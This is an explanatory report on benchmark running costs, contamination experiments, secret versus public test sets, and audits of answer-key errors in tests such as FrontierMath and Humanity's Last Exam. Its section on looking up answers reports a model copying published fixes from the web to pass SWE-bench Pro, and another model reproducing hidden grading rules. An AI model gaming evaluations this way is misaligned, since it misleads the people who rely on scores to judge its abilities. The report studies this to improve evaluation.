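A test can be very expensive to run even if its questions cost almost nothing. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, catalogues on a website. About 650 were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 of these that seemed especially important and difficult, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced them as a benchmark in September.

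Nobody needed to know the answers, because a model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind's public library already had Lean versions of 50 of the 68 statements. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed. The problems cost very little compared with the $7,500 that Epoch AI had offered for each Tier 4 FrontierMath problem.

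Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Nearly every attempt used all its money, so a model that solves nothing costs

68 × $300 = $20,400

to test. Epoch AI tested five models, which must have cost about $100,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra again with larger budgets and different scaffolds, and it solved three more problems. The successful attempts on those three each cost more than $300, so the official score depends partly on the spending limit. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with GPT-6 Astra, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Most of the money went on failed attempts, and the successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384.

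Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems anywhere had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. OpenAI published many of the solutions in a release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI can leave solved problems out when it compares future models, but the test lost a quarter of its problems in about two months. Choosing more from Bloom's website would be cheap, but testing five models on them would cost about another $100,000.

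### Grants and shared results

With enough outside help, a university group can work on the same scale as a company. Shi and colleagues' Harbor study, whose two leaders were at Cornell Tech and Peking University, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and tried every task three times with each scaffold. It used more than $300,000 of computing, close to eight times what HAL cost. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and five Chinese developers supported the work, along with two companies that rent out virtual computers for running agents.

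The project also reduces the work of connecting agents to benchmarks. If every agent needs separate software for every benchmark, 22 agents and 80 benchmarks need 1,760 connections. With a common format, each agent and each benchmark needs only one connection, for a total of 102. Shi and colleagues selected 82 hard tasks from 29 of the benchmarks. Running all 82 cost between $4 and $293, and the best model solved only 28.0%. A university department could afford to run these tasks on every major model release.

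Some grants go directly to benchmark makers. Snorkel AI supports Terminal-Bench through its Open Benchmarks Grants programme, and Snorkel staff have written and reviewed tasks. Free use of models, which OpenAI gave to HAL, may be even more useful to a group that already has researchers. But a group that relies on such gifts needs the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

Sharing results is another way to save money. HAL published the full records of its agents' work, so Ndzomga, who also co-wrote HAL, could study 242 full runs worth about $46,000 without paying for them again. Most of those runs were HAL's own, although Hugging Face calls the study an independent reproduction of HAL's costs. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, gives researchers a standard format for depositing results. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether, after a change to the test,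 people must run the models again, can regrade their old results, or can reuse them unchanged.

Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. That seems too optimistic, because using a result twice only halves the cost, and Ndzomga's method saves about as much or more. An archive of results also can't help with a new model until somebody has paid to test that model.

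### Which tests remain within reach

| Test | Tasks | Typical cost of a full run | Highest listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CyberGym, without extended reasoning | 1,507 | about $3,000 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | about $3,100 | $9,600 |
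| PaperBench | 20 | about $9,500 | – |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | about $20,000 | $20,400 |

The typical costs for the three cheapest tests are medians from Ndzomga, and the typical cost for Terminal-Bench is the median of Snorkel AI's list. The models differ from test to test, so the table is only a rough guide.

University groups do best when somebody else has produced the material and a computer can check the answers. SWE-bench, LiveCodeBench and CyberGym meet both conditions, as does FrontierMath Erdős, although a nonprofit made it. Of the four, only LiveCodeBench is also cheap to run, and it is nearly saturated.

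A university can still make a test that is expensive to run. If the tasks are public, its makers only have to pay for enough runs to show that the test works, and developers can then pay to test their own models. CyberGym spread this way. The makers of a secret test can't leave the runs to developers as easily, because they would have to hand over the questions.

Independent checking is much harder to afford. A group that wants to test every leading model on PaperBench, or to repeat a long agent benchmark often enough to measure reliability, will need hundreds of thousands of dollars, and cheap questions don't reduce that cost. Most groups also can't afford tasks whose human baselines take days.

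Running costs therefore explain the shortage of independent results better than they explain the fall in universities' share of benchmark authors. Money also seems to matter more here than the type of institution. Once companies had covered its costs, the Harbor team did more than most nonprofits could. Epoch AI has far more money than most university groups, yet it gave each model only one official attempt at each Erdős problem.

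## Contamination experiments and the case for secret questions

Unless publishing a benchmark's questions inflates models' scores, the need to keep questions secret can't explain why benchmark-making moved from universities to nonprofits and companies. To measure any inflation, researchers write a new test that matches an old one and compare models' scores on the two. A model that memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones.

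### Fresh copies of old tests

Scale AI made such a copy in 2024, when it had people write GSM1k to match GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one of similar difficulty (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, and the model must find the selling price per share ($44).

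A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a general quality audit. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that their answers were about as large as GSM8k's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

GSM1k seems to match GSM8k well. When people had to pick out the GSM1k problem from a set of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8k and 4.4 from GSM1k in 15 minutes, so the new test may even be slightly easier.

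Models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on both tests. Even the models that dropped could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Perhaps the leading models had seen GSM8k too but were good enough not to need the help. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for only its largest model. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about frontier benchmarks. The best models already scored over 95% on GSM8k, so memory could hardly help them there, but it could help a lot on questions they can't otherwise answer.

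*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) did find large drops in leading models' scores. The researchers, who worked at the AI safety organisation Apart Research, wrote a new version of part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They called this version a retro-holdout, meaning a held-out set written after the original test is public.

A retro-holdout had to pass four checks. Models from before TruthfulQA had to score equally well on the original and new questions, the wording of the two sets had to be about equally varied, and both a trained classifier and people had to fail to tell the sets apart. Twenty-three people tried to pick the new entry out of three and succeeded 31.3% of the time, slightly less than chance. The team then tested 20 models, and some scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5's score fell by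 13.1 points and GPT-4's by 11.1.

The check on difficulty was fairly weak, though. For one of the old models, the margin of error on the difference between the two sets was 8 points, so the new questions could have been several points harder without anyone noticing. That probably can't explain a drop of 16 points, but it could explain much of a smaller one. The study also covered only one category of one test.

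The researchers couldn't copy the rest of TruthfulQA's questions in the same way, because its makers had thrown out many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. Anyone who wants to copy Humanity's Last Exam, which its organisers also filtered against models, will have the same problem once developers retire those models.

A student group could afford this kind of study. Computing costs totaled less than $1,000, and testing one model cost between $1 and $50. Most of the work was writing and rewriting questions until they passed the checks. The team did this without AI so that no model's style would affect the results.

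### Results for current models

Contamination can still raise scores a lot. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 15,000 clean examples, and it averaged 42.5% on six tests. When they replaced some of these examples with three copies of all six tests, the average rose to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised it to 61.2%. The leaked tests therefore raised the average more than half as much as using 80 times as much clean data did.

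Some developers' models were clearly trained on test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, meaning models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's programming problems with their reference solutions, and in one case copied the misspelling "examble".

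The researchers then marked every recited question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 tests:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval recited | Average score | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

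ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a memorised question without relying on memory. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.66%, though it can surely write more working programs than that. The correction also misses questions that a model has seen but doesn't recite, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than 16.6 points.

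Newer tests may have similar problems. DeepSWE, a set of newly written coding tasks, attracted attention in May 2026 because models' scores varied much more on it than on the older SWE-bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. DeepSWE is also harder, so this gap isn't good evidence of contamination.

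By November, models may have become too familiar with DeepSWE's own tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers also seem to include rules from Terminal-Bench's grading programs, which agents aren't supposed to see. One task is to write a piece of four-part music, and the instructions don't give a range for each voice. When the researchers asked the model to list the instructions, it gave all four ranges that the grading program checks. A model could guess these from a harmony textbook, so this example is weak evidence on its own. But an AI judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's answers on 34 of 66 tasks,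 compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3, and better guessing seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

There is good evidence that the leading American models have seen public tests, but much less about how many points this adds to their scores. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were all better at guessing missing parts of old benchmark questions than of newly generated ones. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identification number of a SWE-bench task, the model reproduced both the task and its solution. Zheng, Lin and colleagues use this example to argue for new kinds of coding tests.

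Private tests can also change how developers compare. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 did worse than its developer's report suggested on some tests the report left out, including held-out ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private tests in these comparisons differ from the public ones rather than being matched copies, so open-weight models may just be worse at what the private tests measure.

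### Looking up answers during a test

An agent that can use the web can find a test's answers without having memorised them. Many coding tests use bugs that programmers fixed long ago, so the solutions are often online. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from finding the published fix. When Jain's team at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocked most of the web and removed each project's history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

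Blocking the web also takes away ordinary documentation, which could lower scores even for a model that copied nothing. This effect was probably small, because the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions. Cursor has its own private benchmark and therefore some interest in showing that public ones are unreliable, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

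To prevent this, a group has to keep both the questions and the solutions secret, or control what an agent can reach during the test. Cursor controlled access mainly by deleting files and limiting network access, which a student group can also do for a test with public questions.

### Held-out sets

Keeping a set of questions secret is easy at first. The makers need an encrypted disk, a short list of people with access, and an agreement that question writers won't reuse their work. After that, the makers have to test every new model themselves and investigate odd results for as long as people want scores.

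The questions also become less secret every time the makers test a closed model, because the makers have to send every question in full to the developer's servers, where the developer can store them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with school examinations, where students forget most of the questions and few try to pass them on. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but it could pay experts to work them out.

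Scale AI accepted this risk with GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues thought developers usually don't train on such data, but kept back a small reserve of problems in case they were wrong. Testers can run open-weight models on their own computers or on computers rented from a company that promises to retain nothing. METR and Epoch AI take care to use such companies, according to *How far behind are open models*. For closed models, the best protection is usually a promise from the developer, which testers can't verify because they can't inspect its servers. A well-known institute can probably negotiate such a promise more easily than a few doctoral students can.

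Held-out sets are often small, too, which makes contamination hard to detect. Suppose a group publishes 500 questions and holds back 50, and a model scores about 50%. The standard error of its score on the held-out questions is

√(0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.071

or about 7 points. Including the uncertainty in the public score raises this to 7.4 points for the difference between the two. The held-out score would have to be almost 15 points lower to pass the usual 95% threshold.

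If contamination added 8 points, as much as the largest drop on GSM1k, this comparison would detect it only about one time in five. Scale AI could detect such drops because it had 1,205 new problems, enough to make even a 4-point gap clear. To detect an 8-point gap four times out of five, the group would need nearly 800 held-out questions instead of 50. At GPQA's average cost of about $220 per question, the extra 750 would cost about $165,000. Running the model several times on the same 50 would reduce the randomness in its answers, but the sample of questions would still be small.

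Academics can keep test material secret when they have to. Stanford's HELM project withholds some medical questions because of health-privacy rules. A student group could write the questions and produce the first results, but permanent staff would need to take over maintenance.

### Partly public sets

Many makers compromise by publishing some questions and holding back the rest, as Humanity's Last Exam does. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* calls this an intuitive solution, since a model that does better on the public part than on the secret part has probably benefited from seeing the public questions. Outsiders can also read those questions to see what the test is like. Splitting the questions requires everything that a fully secret set does, plus some care to make the two parts equally hard.

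But training on the public questions can raise scores on the secret ones too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues split a reasoning test called MuSR in half and trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on reworded versions of one half. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing scores on the two would not have revealed the contamination.

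The improvement mostly didn't carry over to related tests, so the model had learned something about MuSR rather than how to reason better in general. The effect was still 10 to 11 points when the reworded questions were cut to about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers chose that rate to match their estimate of how common such near-copies are in real training data. They didn't find any for MuSR itself, however, so the experiment shows only what could happen to a test.

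Near-copies are common for some tests. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its earlier data for equivalents of the simple programming problems in MBPP, and found at least one for every problem. Developers try to remove test questions from their data, mostly by looking for matching text, but no single method found more than 6.5% of the near-copies. A developer can therefore contaminate its model without intending to.

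Makers of partly public tests face a dilemma. If the secret questions closely resemble the public ones, training on the public questions also improves scores on the secret ones. If they don't, a gap between the two scores may only mean that one part is harder. Keeping every question secret avoids the dilemma but gives outsiders much less to examine.

### Replacing questions

Benchmark makers can also keep adding questions that are newer than the models' training data. Truong and colleagues mention an early demonstration from 2023: GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. If the problems' age had made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling among the old problems would have been about 1 in 185,000, so even a sample of ten can show contamination when the gap is that extreme.

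Replacing questions takes less security than hiding them, because the makers can publish each batch after using it. But they need a steady supply of new questions and people to check them. They also have to keep the difficulty constant, or nobody can tell whether a lower score means a worse model or a harder batch. Scale AI discarded 43% of the problems written for GSM1k to get a good set of matching difficulty. To compare old models with new ones, the makers may have to rerun the old models on each batch, which is expensive when testing agents.

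A student group can keep a benchmark updated if somebody else writes the questions, as with LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems. Zheng and colleagues say hand-written tests are usually updated about every two months, which they consider too slow for coding agents. A group could instead have an AI model generate the questions, as *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* does. That makes new questions easy to produce, but somebody still has to check that the questions and answers are right.

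The simplest version is to keep a test secret only until its first results come out. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested twenty models on Financial Touchstone, a set of questions about companies' annual reports. Its makers had kept the questions off the public web so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. Any student group can do this, because it needs no staff after publication. But the clean results may cover only one generation of models, since a published test can be partly contaminated within months.

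### Restrictive licences

A licence can let people download the questions only if they agree not to republish them or train models on them. This is cheap because a university's legal office can draft the terms, and the makers need only a website that asks people to accept them before downloading.

The terms are hard to enforce. Someone who agreed to them may post a few questions in a forum, and the software that collects training data from the web would copy them without identifying their source. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so the makers would struggle to prove a violation unless a model reproduced the questions as plainly as ERNIE did. Even with proof, a university would have to decide whether to sue a large company over a student project.

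Restrictive terms also make a benchmark less convenient to use, and some registries leave out benchmarks that have them, including the registry Cebrian and colleagues used to rank institutions. Scale AI instead promised to release all of GSM1k under a permissive licence by June 2025 or as soon as three unrelated open models scored 95% on it. Such a promise lets outsiders check the results eventually, but only after the test has lost most of its value.

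### What outsiders can't check

Keeping questions secret prevents contamination, but it also stops outsiders from reproducing the scores, looking for wrong answers or finding out why a model failed. Jain's team had another model read 731 records of Opus 4.8's work and discovered how Opus 4.8 was getting its solutions. Outside researchers couldn't do this on a fully secret test.

Readers also have to trust the benchmark maker's motives. Scale AI uses secret questions for its SEAL rankings, but it also sells training data. Truong and colleagues point out that this data may resemble the secret questions, which would give Scale's customers an advantage even if nobody leaked anything. An AI developer owns many of the questions in FrontierMath.

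Some researchers prefer to publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly expanding the tests. Others think reproducibility matters less than a score that memorization can't inflate. Publishing the questions seems to have done little harm for leading models on easy tests such as GSM8k. The case for secrecy is stronger when a test is used to compare developers that may be less careful with their data, or to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

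### Secret content and public design

Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, want benchmark makers to keep a benchmark's content private, including the questions and answers, and to publish its design. The design is an account of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Their main model is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its organisers keep the questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades, and outside experts review the exam. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests companies' face recognition systems on unseen images and publishes reports on the errors, including differences between demographic groups.

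Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models in which someone rewards work they can't fully observe. A developer that knows programming makes up 90% of a benchmark's score will work mostly on programming. If it knows only that either programming or mathematics will count for 90%, it has a reason to improve at both. In one model, this uncertainty works better than any openly stated rule if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions can favour openness.

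The proposal is unclear about whether scoring rules should be secret. Truong and colleagues first count them as content, which should be private, but later ask makers to publish their scoring criteria as part of the design. A secret formula for combining results would make a ranking very hard to trust. Publishing the formula and hiding only the questions and answers would be a reasonable compromise, although it gives up some of the advantage that the economic models predict.

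Publishing a benchmark's design also doesn't let outsiders find wrong answers in its secret key, and auditors have found such errors. Independent experts could check the key under a confidentiality agreement, but somebody would have to pay them and repeat the check whenever the questions changed. Truong and colleagues say secret content needs active maintenance, such as replacing questions and limiting how often models see them, and they acknowledge that no benchmark they studied fully fits their proposal.

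Students could do much of the design work, which is close to what academics already publish. They could then hand the questions to a permanent body, such as a government institute or a university centre with its own staff, which would keep them secret and run the models on them.

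## What audits found in the answer keys

Audits have found more errors in the harder tests that companies and nonprofits paid experts to write than in MMLU, whose questions students collected from free websites. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, compared with 42% of FrontierMath's problems and perhaps a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The auditors counted different things, so the tests can't be ranked precisely from these figures. But the figures provide no evidence that spending more money and using expert writers made the answer keys more accurate.

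### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before it went into the benchmark. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which it compared to the error rate of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Epoch AI later reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that known uncorrected errors were down to 2% of problems, but it assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

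In spring 2026, Epoch AI used AI to help review the whole set. By 11 May, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right. After a thorough human check, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its changelog. Those 147 problems made up 42% of the original 350. The share of faulty problems was slightly lower in Tier 4 (19 of 50, or 38%) than in the easier tiers (128 of 300, or 43%).

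The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors, since the difference between 5% and 42% is too large to come from an unlucky sample. If 42% of the problems were already faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain no more than one faulty problem about once in 3,500 tries. A reviewer who reads through the writer's solution instead of working out the answer from scratch can easily overlook a slip. Epoch AI described the errors as "small but critical".

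Every model's score rose on the corrected version, but the rankings stayed similar. This is what one would expect if the faults hit all models about equally. Suppose a share e of the problems have keys that mark the right answer wrong. A model that can really solve a share a of the problems then scores about

a × (1 − e)

If 42% of the answers in the key are wrong (e = 0.42), a perfect model would score 58%, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to 5.8 points. The better model would still score higher, but the smaller gap would be harder to tell from luck.

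Errors matter more when people use a score to judge what models can't do. Before the audit, models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath. Allowing for a 10% error rate, Epoch AI concluded that another 20% of the problems were likely too hard for the models of the time. Since the true error rate was about four times as high, many of those problems may have had wrong answer keys.

### Humanity's Last Exam

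FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried its agent on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the exam's answers looked wrong, so FutureHouse examined them with a team of experts. In July 2025 it reported that 29% of the text-only questions in these subjects, plus or minus 3.7 points, had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes the audit at length.

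One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The key's answer is oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it, it would probably be a solid, and published tables of Earth's noble gases don't include it. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The key's answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that this limit applies only to vials and that staff should use an opened ampule immediately.

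Other cases are less clear. One key says that adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse couldn't find a source for this but acknowledged that one might exist. The 29% therefore seems to include some answers that FutureHouse couldn't confirm as well as ones it could refute. FutureHouse also had an interest in finding errors, since its own agent loses points whenever it disagrees with the key.

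The exam's makers checked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and added the result to their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of the questions. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the makers consider closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam, based on audits of 200 questions at a time.

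A larger audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written solution, while several leading models attempted the question eight times. Alibaba's reviewers then made the final decision, approving 668 questions as they stood, revising 1,143, and putting the remaining 689 in an "uncertain" group.

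The reviewers approved a question only if they saw no serious risk of ambiguity, and they left most of the doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities unresolved. Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The results therefore don't show that nearly three-quarters of the exam is faulty.

The score changes allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up

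9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 26%

of the total. The results for four of the other six models in the comparison also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. Some of the uncertain questions are presumably wrong too, so the true rate could be higher.

Some of the revisions are debatable. One question is about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers must work out what share the larger model should accept if both models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had run the check could reasonably defend the original.

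The reviewers also saw the models' answers before deciding on corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but an answer key revised with help from models will tend to agree with models more often, so some of the gain may come from the method. There is no sign that the method favoured Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max gained slightly less than the average model.

The seven models finished in the same order on both versions, apart from a tie that the revision broke. But the corrections helped GPT-5.2 more than the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, and narrowed the gap between them from 7.1 points to 4.9.

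### MMLU and GPQA

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) is the best audit of a university test. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and looked up the original source where they could. They counted a question as faulty if it or its options were unclear, if it had no right answer or several, or if the key was wrong. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions were faulty. Adjusting for the number of questions in each subject gives an estimate of 6.49% for the whole test.

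Error rates varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, and one answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many mistakes came from copying. In college chemistry, the second half of a long question sometimes became option A, so the original option D was dropped. An expert writing new questions would be unlikely to make this kind of mistake, and anyone with the original exam can find it quickly.

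These errors could affect rankings within a subject. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B came 16th on all the questions, only three points behind the leader, and joint first on the sound ones. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the wrong answers.

GPQA's makers could estimate its errors from the checks they had already paid for. In *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, one of them reports that experts gave the keyed answer 65% of the time across all 546 questions, so up to about a third of the questions might contain mistakes. But in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert later admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to

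65% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 74%

and lowers the maximum share of faulty questions to 26%. Even a faulty question may have a usable answer. One of GPQA's physics questions contains a wrong formula, but a physicist who contacted the makers could still tell which option they meant.

The 26% doesn't apply to GPQA Diamond, which includes only questions whose keys both experts supported, apart from clear slips. If a four-option question has a wrong key and two experts guess independently, both will match it one time in 16. The author therefore expects few errors in Diamond, though experts can share a misconception.

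Recent scores support this. Mythos 5 gave the keyed answer on 94.1% of Diamond questions, so its answers conflict with at most about 6% of the keys. However, it might have memorised some incorrect keyed answers, because the questions are public.

### Comparing the error rates

| Test | Questions checked | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 chosen at random within subjects | Unclear wording, wrong key, or no single right answer | 6.5% |
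| GPQA, all questions | 546 | An expert disagreed with the key and admitted no mistake | up to 26% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, by FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Conflict with published research | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, by its makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with the key | 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, by Alibaba | All text-only questions | Reviewers changed the wording or answer | about 26% |
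| FrontierMath | All 350 | Epoch AI corrected or removed the problem | 42% |

These figures are hard to compare because GPQA's is an upper limit, while the others are estimates or counts. FutureHouse also chose subjects where it had already noticed problems, and the auditors had different tools. Epoch AI's estimate for FrontierMath rose from 5% to 42% when it changed its method, and an AI-assisted review of MMLU might find more errors than the experts did in 2024.

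Harder questions are also harder to check. An expert can often check the answer to an MMLU question with a textbook, but may need days for the hardest FrontierMath problems. Even with better mathematicians than any university, Epoch AI could have ended up with more errors because their task was much harder.

Paying people to check questions seems to have improved accuracy more than paying people to write them. Most of the paid time on GPQA went on checking, and its Diamond subset includes only the best-supported questions. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA came from a university group, so careful checking didn't require a company or a large nonprofit.

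### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions only if leading models failed them. Models were also marked wrong when they answered correctly but the answer key was wrong. The filter therefore removed many sound questions but kept nearly all of those with wrong keys.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 10% have wrong keys. Models solve 80% of the 900 sound questions, which leaves 180. They can't get credit on the 100 faulty ones unless they happen to make the same mistake as the writer, so assume that all 100 remain. The test now has 280 questions, and

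100 / 280 ≈ 36%

of them have wrong keys. The writers were no more careless than before, but the error rate has more than tripled. With better models that solve 95% of the sound questions, only 45 of those would remain, and wrong keys would make up 69% of the test.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes the general rule as

θ = π × c / f

where π is the share of wrong answers before filtering, c is the share of those that survive, f is the share of all questions that survive, and θ is the share of wrong answers afterwards. In the first example, π is 0.1, c is 1 and f is 0.28.

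About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts to write questions for Humanity's Last Exam, or 19%, got past the models. If every question with a wrong answer key got past them, wrong keys in only roughly 3% to 5% of the attempts would be enough to produce an error rate of 18% to 29%. The real starting rate was probably higher, because reviewers later removed some bad questions, and many attempts may have been revisions of the same question. FutureHouse also blamed the incentive to beat the models, which it thought led people to write trick questions that confused even the writers and reviewers.

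Guo, who works at Meta, measured the effect on ImageNet. People have relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images, so the wrong labels are known fairly well. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images on which all 66 image-recognition models in the main analysis were marked wrong, 61% had wrong labels.

By the formula, these figures mean that only about 21% of the wrong labels survived, far fewer than the numerical example assumes. The models often gave the same wrong label as the dataset, perhaps because they had learned from similar mistakes in training. But only 1.7% of the correct labels survived, so a wrong label was still about 12 times as likely to survive as a correct one. On a test with short written answers, a model is less likely to match the writer's mistake by chance, so a larger share of the wrong keys should survive.

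Careful checking can remove the extra label errors that come from keeping only images a model gets wrong. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects from photographs that one model had misclassified. Guo found wrong labels on about 10% of the images, no more than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images that came from ImageNet had no correct label, even after 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed. But correcting those labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point and moved the top ten models by at most two places.

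The difficulty of checking research-level mathematics is a more likely main cause of FrontierMath's errors than the practice of rewarding mathematicians for stumping o4-mini. Epoch AI used that filter only in Tier 4, which had a slightly lower error rate than the other tiers. The difference could be chance, since Tier 4 has just 50 problems, but there is no sign that the filter increased errors.

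Models can help find wrong keys because they tend to agree with one another when the key is wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. One referred to a picture that wasn't in the dataset, and in another a typo had left no well-formed correct option. Doctors haven't confirmed which of the 107 are faulty. Agreement among models is also often misleading. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. A further, mostly automated check of about 1,000 flagged questions found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, so replacing the keys with the models' answers would have introduced more errors than it fixed.

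### How secrecy delays correction

FrontierMath came out in November 2024, and its corrected version followed 19 months later. Outsiders could do little to speed up the correction because only twelve of the problems are public. If someone checked all twelve and found five faulty, they could conclude only that the error rate for the whole benchmark was probably between 15% and 72%, assuming the public problems are typical.

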